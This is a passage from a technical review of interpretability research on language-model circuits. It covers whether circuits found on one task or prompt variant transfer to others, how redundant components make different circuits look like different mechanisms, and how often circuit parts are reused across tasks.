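The result holds fairly widely. Across the ten combinations of model and task pair that they tested with EAP-IG, every mixed circuit scored at least 0.46 on both of its tasks, while circuits found on one task alone scored below 0.30 on the other in 13 of 20 cases. The clearest case was GPT-2 small on indirect objects and sequence completion, the task of continuing a repeated list of words. The sequence-completion circuit scored −0.47 on indirect objects, worse than ablating every component, but the mixed circuit scored 0.63 on both tasks. Uneven mixtures also worked. When only 30 per cent of the prompts were indirect-object prompts, the circuit reached 88 per cent of the score of one found on those prompts alone.

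The cruder method, EAP, showed the same pattern in seven of nine combinations. One exception was the mixture of addition and entity binding in Llama, where the circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding, so the search had effectively found a circuit for addition alone. Rai and colleagues therefore claim only that a search can, but doesn't always, merge two mechanisms without this showing in the faithfulness score.

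### Variants of the same task

A dataset for a single task may contain prompts that a model handles with different mechanisms. This would be easier to miss than a mixture of two clearly different tasks, such as addition and entity binding. To investigate this, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity of the prompts (three people instead of two), their syntax (passive instead of active) or their subject matter (letters instead of names). They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on other variants that differed in only one of these respects.

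If Cᵢ is the circuit found on variant i and Dⱼ the test prompts of variant j, the shortfall is

Δ = f(Cⱼ, Dⱼ) − f(Cᵢ, Dⱼ)

The shortfall is how much worse the borrowed circuit does on variant j than the circuit found there. Some of it could come from the choice of test prompts, so the researchers repeatedly drew two random samples from each variant's 200 test prompts and recorded how much the same circuit's scores on them differed. They set each variant's noise floor at the value that only 5 per cent of these differences exceeded, and counted a transfer as failed when the shortfall was larger than the higher of the two variants' floors. The floors varied widely, with a median of 5.6 percentage points.

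| Task | Pairs that transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All tasks | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions. But entity binding had the most variants and accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mainly describe that task. Circuits for sequence completion always transferred, and the two one-way results for addition came from shortfalls of no more than about 0.03. The number of mechanisms seems to vary from task to task.

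In the most striking case, the prompts list eight boxes and differ only in which box they ask about. Most people would probably call this one task. But on questions about the eighth box in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit found using those questions scores 0.93, while the circuit found using questions about the first box scores 0.27. (The paper's main text gives the first-box circuit's drop as 0.93 to 0.27, but the detailed results give that circuit 0.80 on its own prompts.) Most of the drop occurs at the eighth box, since the first-box circuit scores at least 0.68 on questions about each of the first seven. Rai and colleagues point out that other researchers had recently identified three interacting mechanisms in entity binding where earlier work described one circuit.

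They treat the seven pairs that failed both ways as their best evidence for separate mechanisms. Three are the change from names to letters in indirect-object prompts, one in each of the three models. Another, in Llama, compares prompts about three people with prompts that repeat both names. The remaining three involve questions about the eighth box. Some of the failures are large and others slight. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on names scored 0.56 on letters, while the circuit found on letters scored 0.83. In Qwen, the eighth-box circuit scored 0.92 on questions about the fourth box, while the fourth-box circuit scored 0.98.

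The circuits' edges differed less than the transfer results might suggest. A common measure of overlap, the Jaccard index, divides the number of edges two circuits share by the number that appear in either. Its median was 0.45 for pairs that failed to transfer in either direction, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways. Two random circuits of this size would overlap by about 0.03. But two circuits found on separate halves of the same variant overlapped by only 0.58, so for most pairs of variants, the circuits differed little more than two circuits for the same variant.

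### What a one-way transfer can mean

Nearly two-thirds of the pairs transferred in only one direction, which is harder to interpret. One mechanism might include the other. In Llama, the indirect-object circuit found on prompts about three people scores 0.98 on prompts about two, but the circuit found on prompts about two people scores 0.57 on prompts about three. We would expect this if both kinds of prompt used the same mechanism, with an extra part that only the three-person prompts need.

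Rai and colleagues also allow that the two mechanisms could be distinct but partly overlap. One variant's circuit may have more edges than that variant needs and happen to include those the other variant needs, while the other variant's circuit lacks some of the edges the first needs.

Their detailed results suggest that some pairs transfer in only one direction because the search did badly on one of the variants. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on passive sentences scores only 0.52 on passive sentences, while a circuit found on active sentences that name the subject first scores 0.85 on them. On those active sentences, the passive circuit scores 0.13 lower than the active one, so the pair counts as a one-way transfer. This asymmetry is therefore weak evidence that the model has a separate mechanism for the passive.

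The test also detects a failure to transfer only when a circuit scores too low. In Qwen, the circuit found on lists of eight boxes scores 1.98 on lists of two, almost twice the model's own score of 1. This counts as a transfer, even though the circuit doesn't match the model. Some of the transfers in the table may therefore be failures in which the circuit scores far above the model.

### Sorting the prompts before the search

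As a remedy, Rai and colleagues propose dividing the prompts into groups and then running an existing circuit search method on each group. They call the general idea data-driven circuit discovery and tried one way of forming the groups.

Their method first computes an attribution score for every edge on every prompt, which gives about ten thousand to a million scores per prompt, depending on the model. For each prompt, it then keeps the smallest set of edges whose absolute scores add up to at least 99 per cent of the total. If four edges had scores of 50, 30, 19.5 and 0.5, it would keep the first three. It marks each edge as kept or not and discards the scores. Principal component analysis, a standard technique for summarizing long lists of numbers, reduces these marks to 20 numbers per prompt. An algorithm called k-means then groups prompts with similar numbers. The number of groups is chosen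 using the gap statistic, which compares how tight the groups are with how tight they would be in random data. The method never uses the task or variant labels.

When the method sorted mixtures of prompts from different tasks, every group contained prompts from a single task in all three models. In GPT-2 small, it made three groups of sequence-completion prompts and four of indirect-object prompts, and the circuits from each task scored near zero on almost all prompts from the other. Splitting the prompts at random gave circuits that were faithful to both tasks.

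Results within a single task were weaker. For the seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction, between 87 and 100 per cent of the prompts fell into groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50 per cent for random groups. The circuits from those groups clearly specialized in different variants in four of the seven cases, while random splits showed a boundary in two. For the other 129 pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones. The researchers also made the task easier here by setting the number of groups to the number of variants. The gap statistic typically gave ten groups when there were two or three variants.

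The sorting can also be no better than the attribution scores it uses, and someone still has to work out what the prompts in each group have in common. Rai and colleagues present the groups as hypotheses about mechanisms, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

### A circuit for every prompt

Groups can also come after the circuits. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, developed a method called ACC++ that finds a circuit for a single prompt from one run of the model, with no contrast prompt and no averaging over a dataset. It asks why each attention head attends where it does. Before softmax, the attention that position d pays to an earlier position s depends on the vectors x_d and x_s in the residual stream and on a matrix of trained weights, which a standard decomposition splits into pairs of directions u and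 v, each pair with a strength σ:

score = Σₖ σₖ (x_d · uₖ)(vₖ · x_s)

Each vector x is a sum of what earlier components have added, so every term divides further into contributions from single components along single directions. Franco and colleagues call these contributions signals. ACC++ starts from the heads that directly affect the logit of the right answer. For each head, it ranks the signals by their effect on the attention weight and removes them, largest first, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges of the circuit. The method then repeats this for the heads that sent those signals, and so on back through the network.

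One study traced circuits for indirect-object prompts with 15 wordings and both orders of names, using only prompts that the model answered correctly, and grouped the circuits by how many signals they shared. GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two groups, one from prompts that mention the indirect object first and the other from prompts that mention the subject first. Wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the groups were smaller and more numerous, and they followed the wording. Both models do the task, but they differ in which prompts have similar circuits, and this difference could not have been predicted by analyzing the task alone.

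Rai and colleagues provide some independent support for this split. They sorted prompts using attribution scores instead of attention, and most GPT-2 prompts still separated by the order of names. In Qwen and Llama, their method grouped the two orders together, so the split may not exist in larger models.

In GPT-2 small, many of the same heads appear in both groups of circuits, including one of the three name movers, but this name mover receives different information in each group. When the subject comes first, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that an automated labelling system described as "second item in a parallel pair", and the name mover attends to the marked name. When the indirect object comes first, it isn't the second item, and the name mover relies on vaguer signals about repeated structures. This fits Wang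 and colleagues' earlier finding, from patching, that the S-inhibition heads carry the position of the repeated name as well as its identity.

A language model wrote these descriptions, and another judged them. In GPT-2 small, 63 per cent of the signals were interpretable, compared with 50 per cent in Pythia-160M and 31 per cent in the larger Gemma-2 2B, but the statistical test used only separates meaningful descriptions from noise. ACC++ also does not trace what caused the outputs of MLP layers, so every circuit is missing part of the mechanism.

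Franco and colleagues then translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese and tested it on mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits again grouped first by the order of names, then by language within each group. The same components recurred across languages, but the signals between them were often specific to one language. Languages that linguists class as closely related had more similar circuits. The distance between circuits had a correlation of 0.83 with distance in syntax and 0.88 with distance in ancestry. The four languages give only six pairs to compare, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

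mGPT appears to have one mechanism for all four languages if we compare components, but several related ones if we compare signals. Nothing in the experiment makes either comparison the right one, and a finer comparison will nearly always find more differences.

### Does every wording need its own circuit?

Differences between circuits would mean little if they came from noise in the search, so Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) first tried to reduce that noise in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. EAP-IG assumes that an edge's value changes evenly between the contrast prompt and the original. Suppose that, in two equal steps from one prompt to the other, the value goes from 0 to 1.8 and then to 2, while the score rises by 4 per unit in the first step and not at all in the second. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient, 2, by the total change, 2, and estimates an effect of 4.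 Their method, CEAP, multiplies each step's gradient by the change in that step and gets the correct effect, 4 × 1.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 7.2. When they drew new samples of prompts from the same templates, CEAP's circuits changed less than EAP-IG's, or at worst about as much.

The wording of a prompt still affected its circuit. The study found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts in several templates, which tested identifying indirect objects, predicting later years, and subject–verb agreement (following "The book on the table" with a singular verb). In both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, circuits from different templates differed. For agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates formed two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits in the same group and almost no shared edges between circuits from different groups. This division is much sharper than the one Rai and colleagues found, but the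 two studies used different tasks and circuit sizes, and finding circuits from single prompts doesn't average out the differences between prompts.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase the task in endless ways. For the same reason, they conclude that researchers who change a model's behaviour by editing a circuit can't be sure what will happen with a new phrasing. In one example, a circuit encouraged plural verbs on one prompt, but when they patched it into another prompt, the model came to favour singular verbs.

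The warning about editing is well founded, but the argument about completeness is too strong. An unlimited number of templates would rule out a complete circuit only if new templates kept adding new circuits. In the clearest example given, the templates shared two circuits. A hundred more might use the same two circuits or new ones, and nobody can tell without testing them.

Franco and colleagues respond to this variety by studying units smaller than tasks, while Wu and colleagues see it as a defect in the models. Wu and colleagues argue that a task is roughly a set of prompts that a person can handle with one procedure, so one circuit should be enough, and a model that uses several is storing redundant procedures. They tested whether training a model to have mostly zero weights, which is known to shrink circuits, would force it to merge them. As the number of non-zero weights fell, circuits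 from different templates overlapped more, but circuits from entirely different tasks did too, to a similar extent. The extra overlap may only mean that each part has to do more jobs because there are fewer parts. Wu and colleagues also assume that different circuits carry out different procedures, but two circuits can differ in structure and still do the same thing.

Wu and colleagues caution that faithfulness on a single prompt can be misleading. On one agreement prompt, faithfulness was 0.27 away from its ideal value of 1 for a circuit with 31 edges, but about 80 away for a larger circuit. Such extremes usually occurred when the intact model's score barely changed between the original and contrast prompts, which probably also explains the extreme percentages that Miller and colleagues found. A very poor score on one prompt is therefore not a sign that the model handles that prompt by a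 different mechanism.

### Stable circuits and generalization

A model that uses one procedure throughout a task should handle unfamiliar examples better than one that switches between several. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) tests this idea using a "soft circuit", which scores every edge by the average change in performance when that edge is ablated, rather than deciding which edges are in the circuit. To compare two parts of a task, Sun ranks the edges by importance in each and correlates the rankings. A model is stable on the task if the correlations are high on average.

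Using one mechanism is desirable only when the examples call for the same procedure. Logical expressions make a good test because we know when the procedure should change. In an expression that contains only "not" and a truth value, brackets never affect the answer. Yet phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, had significantly different soft circuits with and without brackets, and adding them cut its performance by 40 per cent. Once an expression also contains "and", brackets can change the answer, so a competent model should treat expressions with and without them differently. Phi-1.5's circuits did differ in this case, and its performance was much steadier.

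In another experiment, Sun asked two larger models whether sentences such as "Santi Cazorla scored a touchdown" were plausible. Prompting them to reason step by step made them more accurate and their soft circuits more alike across five random portions of the dataset. As he acknowledges, random portions don't separate different kinds of question, so the experiment measures how much circuits vary between samples, not whether the models handle different kinds of question the same way.

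Sun's largest experiment divided addition into 64 parts according to the number of digits in each number, from one to eight. In Gemma-2 2B, problems with the longer number first had different soft circuits from problems with the longer number second. Accuracy also differed, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points, although swapping the numbers doesn't change the sum. This is consistent with the idea that unstable circuits cause errors, but low accuracy could also make circuits appear unstable. When a model already gets most answers wrong, ablation can't reduce its performance much further, and the ranking of edges becomes noisier. Sun did not test whether making a circuit more stable raises accuracy.

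How many groups the 64 parts form depends on how similar two soft circuits must be to count as equivalent. If the required correlation is 0.4, they form one group, which suggests that all the additions share some important components. At 0.6 they form roughly five, including one for numbers of equal length. As the requirement approaches 1, each part forms its own group, and by that standard Gemma-2 2B has 64 ways of adding two numbers.

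## Can circuits that look different be the same mechanism?

In a network with redundant parts, different circuits can implement the same mechanism. The claim that Gemma-2 2B has 64 ways of adding assumes that each different circuit is a different mechanism.

### A redundant network

In an invented network, heads A and B both detect a repeated name and add the same signal to the residual stream. Head C needs only one copy of the signal to raise the logit of the other name by 4, and a second copy makes almost no difference. If a researcher ablates only A or only B, the logit still rises by about 4, because the remaining head supplies the signal. The rise disappears only when both are ablated, or when C is. Testing one head at a time would therefore suggest that neither A nor B matters, although the network needs one of them. Philosophers call this overdetermination, meaning that each of two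 causes is enough to produce the effect.

A search like ACDC deletes any component whose removal barely lowers the score. If it tests A first, it deletes A and then keeps B, because removing B would now lower the score by 4 points, so the result is {B, C}. If it tests B first, the result is {A, C}.

Small differences between prompts can also change which head the search keeps. Suppose heads A and B do the same job on every prompt, and the search always tests A first and deletes a head if the score falls by less than 0.01. On prompts with common names, removing A lowers the score by 0.009, so the search returns {B, C}. On prompts with rare names, removing A lowers it by 0.011 and removing B lowers it by 0.009, so the search returns {A, C}. These results could easily be misread as showing that the network handles common and rare names with different heads.

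### Copying common and rare words

Bayat Makou and colleagues found something similar in real language models. Their prompts consist of five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, after which the model should predict the target. The rule is the same whatever the words are. They varied only how common the words were in the models' training data, using four frequency bands and a control condition that mixed them. For each of the five conditions, they drew three separate datasets and ran ACDC on each in five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

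The circuits appear to depend on word frequency. Circuits from the same frequency band overlap slightly more than circuits from different bands, and the difference is statistically reliable in all five models. In the largest model, the average Jaccard index is 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. Circuits for rarer words also have more edges in the four larger models.

Circuits from different samples of the same band differ nearly as much as circuits from different bands. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 per cent of a band's edges appear in all three of its circuits, yet each circuit does about as well on the other samples as on its own. Circuits also work on other bands, with accuracy on average only two or three percentage points lower than on their own band.

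In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, circuits transferred much better in one direction than the other, which the average does not show. Circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1 per cent on more common words, but circuits from the two more common bands scored only 71.7 per cent on rarer words. By Rai and colleagues' standard, this would probably count as one-way transfer. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to circuit size, since the larger circuits for rare words contain most of the edges that the smaller ones use.

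They also examined what the differing edges contribute. They began with a strict core, the edges that appear in the circuits for all five conditions, and added the edges that they classed as specific to one band. If this raises accuracy by Δ_own on that band and by an average of Δ_other on the other conditions, the transfer efficiency is

TE = Δ_other / Δ_own

A TE of 1 means that the added edges help every condition equally, and a TE near 0 means that they help only their own condition. In the largest model, the gains were 0.756 and 0.733, so TE was 0.97. Across the five models, it ranged from 0.81 to 0.97. The gains equal the gap between the strict core and the full circuit, so the added edges probably include everything outside the core, not only edges unique to one band. The high TE is therefore stronger evidence that whole circuits work across conditions than that band-specific parts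 do.

An advantage of about 2 or 3 percentage points remains on the home band. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to the ablation method, because it disappeared when they replaced outputs with zeros. This is weak evidence, since zero ablation left the three largest models' circuits barely able to do the task.

The strict core, which contains only the edges found in all five conditions, performs badly on its own, recovering only 14 per cent of the full circuits' accuracy in the largest model. A core of edges that appear in at least three of the five conditions recovers at least 99 per cent in every model above 70 million parameters. The invented network shows how these results can both be true. If three searches keep A and the other two keep B, the only head common to all five is C, which does nothing without a signal. Keeping the heads found in at least three searches gives {A, C}, which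 is a working circuit.

The 85-point gain from keeping all of a component's outgoing edges was for the strict core in the largest model. In the smallest model, the gain was 22 points. In the invented network, A might be in the core because of its connection to another head. Keeping all of A's outgoing edges would then restore its connection to C, which the search had dropped. The core would look nearly complete, which would hide the fact that different searches had chosen different routes.

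### Swapping internal states

Transfer tests compare only circuits' outputs. To compare internal states, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the residual stream at the end of a prompt from one band and inserted it into a run on a prompt from another band. In the four larger models, the output changed to the first prompt's target at least 94 per cent of the time for every pair of bands. Success rates for swaps between bands were within 0.4 percentage points of those for swaps within a band. Control swaps in the first three layers never worked, so the method distinguishes between layers.

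The high figures come from the layer where swaps worked best, the last layer in three models and a late one in the other two. By then the stream has to encode the next word, so the swaps show that the bands share a format for the answer, but are weaker evidence that the model reaches it in the same way. The heads provide better evidence. Induction heads copy a token by attending to what followed an earlier occurrence of the same text. In the largest model, all 25 heads with this attention pattern belong to the strict core.

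The model settles on its prediction later for rare words than for common ones. The researchers decoded the residual stream at each layer as if it were the last, and found that the prediction settled 61 to 72 per cent of the way through the network for common words and 78 to 90 per cent for rare ones. They could not explain the delay. The delay doesn't matter if the phenomenon being explained is copying the right word, but an explanation of how quickly the answer forms would have to include what causes it.

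### Would the tests notice two mechanisms?

A finding of no difference means little if the tests can't detect one, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the network should copy a token from the prompt or recall an answer from a memorized table. Seven networks learned both rules. In six of these, ablating attention heads damaged copying but not recall, while ablating MLP layers had the opposite effect.

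The researchers ran the same search and tests on these six networks. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly between samples. Circuits for different rules overlapped by only 0.211, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other (transfer efficiency −0.056). The tests can evidently separate two mechanisms when one relies on attention heads and the other on MLP layers, but mechanisms in a pretrained language model may be harder to separate.

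The team also repeated the main comparison on subject–verb agreement, where the model had to choose "is" or "are" with a noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb. The three bands they could match for word length again gave different circuits that transferred well, with efficiencies of 0.94 to 0.99. Edges present in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the accuracy. Only one model showed a reliable advantage on the home band, of 1.9 percentage points. Circuits for rare words were not consistently larger here, and the direction of better transfer reversed in four models. This supports the view that the asymmetry in copying came from circuit size.

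Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They studied one model family and two tasks, varied only word frequency, and drew three samples per condition. In the copying task, the transfer test could miss advantages smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. ACDC kept or removed each edge at all token positions together, so circuits for different frequency bands could use the same edge at different positions. They could also use different features inside the same component. The researchers claim direct evidence that the search is unstable and that different small circuits can account for one behaviour. They leave open whether the model contains several independent pathways, a form of what biologists call degeneracy, because testing this would require targeted ablations of several circuits.

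### Listing every circuit

In a small enough network, researchers can examine every possible circuit instead of relying on a search. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time with the rest of the network removed. For each circuit, they listed the ways of interpreting its neurons as logic gates that fitted the neurons' activity, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit.

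They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms. For example, XOR can be computed as "x or y, but not both", or as "x without y, or y without x". They swapped internal states and looked for sets of neurons that behaved exactly as a candidate's intermediate steps required. They found 159 ways of matching neurons to steps, with at least one perfect match for each algorithm. Some of the 85 circuits may differ only by a connection that has no effect on the answer, but the two algorithms are harder to reconcile because they involve different intermediate steps.

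Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic functions together reduced the number, but going beyond four functions had no clear further effect. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may be different, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

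### Circuits that avoid each other

Nobody can list every circuit in GPT-2 small, but researchers can search for circuits that differ as much as possible. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a mask that switches edges on or off, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing edges. They set everything outside the circuit to zero. On the indirect object task they found two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that each chose the right name on every test prompt. The two shared 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1 per cent, compared with about 46 edges, or 1.9 per cent, for random circuits of the same sizes. Even without the penalty, circuits from two searches with different random starting points overlapped by only 18.5 per cent. On eight other tasks, they found pairs of accurate circuits that overlapped by between 5.1 and 11 per cent.

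Chen and colleagues conclude that a model does not have a unique circuit for a task. Their measure of success makes this easier to show, because a circuit only has to give the right name a higher logit than the wrong one. A circuit that always put "Mary" ahead by 0.1 would score 100 per cent, although Wang and colleagues measured an average lead of about 3.5 in the intact model. When Chen and colleagues used another method and trained circuits only to choose the right answer, the least similar pair overlapped by 6 per cent. When they trained the circuits to match the model's probabilities for every token, the least similar pair overlapped by 34 per cent. Having more to explain reduced the range of possible circuits, as it did for the networks that Méloux and colleagues trained on several functions.

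The circuits are also less independent than their small overlap suggests. Removing the first circuit from the full model cuts accuracy to 46 per cent, close to chance for a choice between two names, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges are still there. If the second circuit were an independent pathway in the intact model, accuracy should stay high. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched off.

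The circuits from twenty searches with the penalty shared only 11 edges. Those 11 edges alone gave more than 90 per cent accuracy, although Chen and colleagues take the small overlap as evidence against a common core. Three of them gave 86.7 per cent. These three form a chain from the input to the first MLP layer, then to one attention head in layer 10, then to the output. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or above, but removing any two lowered it to about 31 per cent. Ablating one edge at a time would therefore have missed their importance, as it would with A and B. Because removing one edge already breaks the chain, the further drop after removing a second means that these edges also contribute by other routes.

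Chen and colleagues also offer a proof that different circuits can give the same answers, but it is weaker evidence than their experiments. They assume that the effects of edges on the logits add up, and they round each circuit's total effect to steps of size δ. If there are more circuits than possible rounded totals, at least two circuits must share a total, and their logits will differ by no more than δ, apart from errors in the approximation. But each total includes at least one number per prompt, so the possible totals can outnumber the circuits. The proof treats each attention head or MLP layer as a single edge, which gives GPT-2 small 156 edges and at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. With only three possible values per prompt, 100 prompts allow 3¹⁰⁰ totals, which is more than the number of circuits, so the proof doesn't guarantee that any two share a total. A finer graph would have more circuits,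 but the proof also assumes that the circuits' logits stay close to the intact model's, which is much of what needs to be shown.

How often alternative circuits exist may depend on the model's confidence. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained models answering ordinary questions. Alternatives were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

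### Three ways to compare mechanisms

Researchers can compare circuits by their edges, by whether they transfer, or by whether their internal states are interchangeable. With any of these methods, they can mistake two mechanisms for one (lumping) or one for two (splitting).

Comparing edges counts {A, C} and {B, C} as different circuits, although they are two samples of one redundant arrangement. It can also count different mechanisms as the same, because the same name mover can receive different information depending on the order of the names, as Franco and colleagues show. The result also depends on which units are compared. Chen and colleagues' two indirect-object circuits share 4.1 per cent of their edges but 64.2 per cent of their nodes. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components look alike even for different tasks, while circuits made of neurons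 vary between examples of one task.

Transfer correctly groups {A, C} with {B, C}, but it also groups any mechanisms that give the same answers on the prompts tested. Suppose A detects that a name is repeated, while B marks whichever name comes first. If the repeated name always comes first, both circuits score perfectly, and only changing the order of the names would distinguish them. For XOR, testing every possible input would not distinguish the two algorithms, because they agree on all four. Transfer also groups different mechanisms when a circuit is large enough to contain both, like the mixed circuits that Rai and colleagues found. It treats one mechanism as two when a search leaves out a part that only some prompts need.

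Swapping internal states can distinguish mechanisms that give the same answers, but the result depends on where researchers make the swap. Under both rules in the two-rule task, the stream must eventually encode the answer, so a swap just before the output would probably succeed and make copying and memorized recall look like the same mechanism. A swap can also fail between two runs of the same algorithm if they encode the same information differently, for instance at different strengths, and one mechanism would then look like two. Even perfect swaps did not show which algorithm the XOR network used.

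The most convincing evidence that two circuits found on different prompts are the same mechanism would be that each also works on the other's prompts and that several of their intermediate steps can be swapped successfully. To find out whether two parts are redundant, researchers have to remove each one separately and then both together.

### When prompts do need different mechanisms

The failed transfers between variants of a task may still reflect real differences in mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the sentence pattern and the rule fixed and changed only how common the words were. Rai and colleagues changed the number of people, the syntax or the box in question, any of which could require extra steps. In both studies, edge overlap was a poor predictor of whether circuits would transfer. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits in the largest Pythia model mostly transferred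 with an average overlap of 0.37, while the circuits that failed to transfer in either direction for Rai and colleagues typically overlapped more.

GPT-2 small may have several possible circuits for one kind of prompt and also different mechanisms for different kinds. When Chen and colleagues banned the three-edge chain from their search, they found no circuit more than 80 per cent accurate on a mixture of both orders of names, but they did find accurate circuits when they searched on each order separately. This fits the split by order of names that Franco and colleagues found, although a circuit that handles only one order is also easier to find.

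Redundant heads can still make the result of a transfer test misleading. Suppose heads A and B both supply the signal on active sentences, but only A does on passive ones. A search on active sentences might return {A, C}, which transfers to the passive, or {B, C}, which doesn't. Researchers would then report one mechanism or two depending on which head the search happened to delete, so they should repeat the search several times before treating a failed transfer as evidence of a second mechanism.

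## What does a circuit explain when its parts serve many tasks?

A circuit that transfers to every prompt for its task may still consist of parts that the model uses for almost everything. Removing them would ruin both that task and others, so we would learn little from a list of them about how the model does a particular task, such as finding an indirect object. To rule this out, researchers test specificity, meaning whether removing a circuit harms its own task more than other tasks.

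### From names to coloured objects

Shared parts seemed helpful at first, because if a model handled every task in its own way, a full set of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) looked for parts that recur across indirect object identification and a task about coloured objects. A typical prompt for the coloured-objects task gives one worked example, then lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter and asks what colour the pencil is. The researchers used GPT-2 Medium because GPT-2 small did badly on this task.

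The circuits for indirect objects and coloured objects are similar. In both, some heads detect a repeated word ("John" or "pencil"), and mover heads copy one of the candidate answers to the output. The circuits differ mainly between these steps. For indirect objects, inhibition heads steer the movers away from the repeated name. For coloured objects, "content gatherer" heads bring information about the pencil to the end of the prompt, which directs the movers' attention. Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 (78 per cent) are in both. By contrast, only 3 of the 18 components in the circuit for predicting later years are also in the indirect-object circuit.

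GPT-2 Medium got 49.6 per cent of the colours right, although its answer was always one of the three listed. Its inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours. When Merullo and colleagues forced three inhibition heads and one negative mover head to attend only to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent, with no new mistakes.

The researchers had to know the right answer to do this, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could have solved the task unaided. The negative mover also lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at wrong answers was almost certain to help. Changing only the inhibition heads is a better test, because they act mainly through the movers. This raised accuracy to 81.5 per cent, and the movers paid less attention to the wrong colours, as expected from the indirect-object circuit.

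This shows that parts can serve two tasks, but not how often they do. Merullo and colleagues chose the coloured-objects task partly because it needs a strategy similar to the one for the indirect-objects task. The overlap also shrank in larger models. In GPT-2 Large, the two tasks shared five of the ten heads with the most direct effect on each task's answer. In GPT-2 XL they shared none of the top ten, although several heads acted as movers on both tasks. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) concludes that researchers should assume neither reuse nor its absence in a new setting.

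### Removing another task's circuit

Two circuits may share a component because the tasks share an algorithm, or because every task needs that component. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani tried to separate these cases using six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, identifying indirect objects, multiple-choice questions about colours, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions. They studied five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

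The researchers first built a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, using the 10 per cent of nodes with the highest attribution scores. A task's consensus circuit contains every node that appears in at least half of these circuits. If four prompts gave the circuits {A, B}, {A, C}, {A, B} and {B, D}, the consensus circuit would be {A, B}. Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the consensus circuit, which is 75 per cent in this example.

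To measure specificity, they set a circuit's outputs to zero and recorded the fall in accuracy. If Δ(A, B) is the fall on task A after removing task B's circuit, the specificity gap for A is

gap(A) = Δ(A, A) − average of Δ(A, B) over the other tasks B

A gap near zero means that removing another task's circuit hurts performance on A about as much as removing A's own circuit. The researchers repeated the analysis with individual MLP neurons as the nodes, and with relevance patching, a method that changes how EAP calculates gradients.

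| Nodes | Search method | Median reuse | Average specificity gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits of whole components are consistent but hardly specific to a task, while circuits of neurons are specific but hardly consistent. Whole-component circuits found with EAP-IG for two different tasks had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56. Circuits found for the same task with the two search methods overlapped by only 0.23, so changing the method altered a circuit more than changing the task did.

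MLP blocks explain much of the overlap. Llama-3.2-3B's circuits for addition prompts contained all 28 of its MLP blocks, and Gemma 2 2B's contained about 24 of 26. Removing most of a model's MLP blocks should damage nearly any task, and once accuracy has collapsed, the gap can't show which circuit mattered more. Some of the missing specificity therefore comes from treating whole MLP blocks as single units. Zero ablation doesn't explain the small gap, since the gap for EAP-IG was still only 1.6 points when average values were used instead of zeros.

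Of the six tasks Li and Subramani studied, only addition relied on components that mattered much less to the other tasks. When they removed only the components that addition did not share with its paired task, addition lost 95 per cent of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25 per cent. For each of the remaining five tasks, removing the unshared components harmed other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

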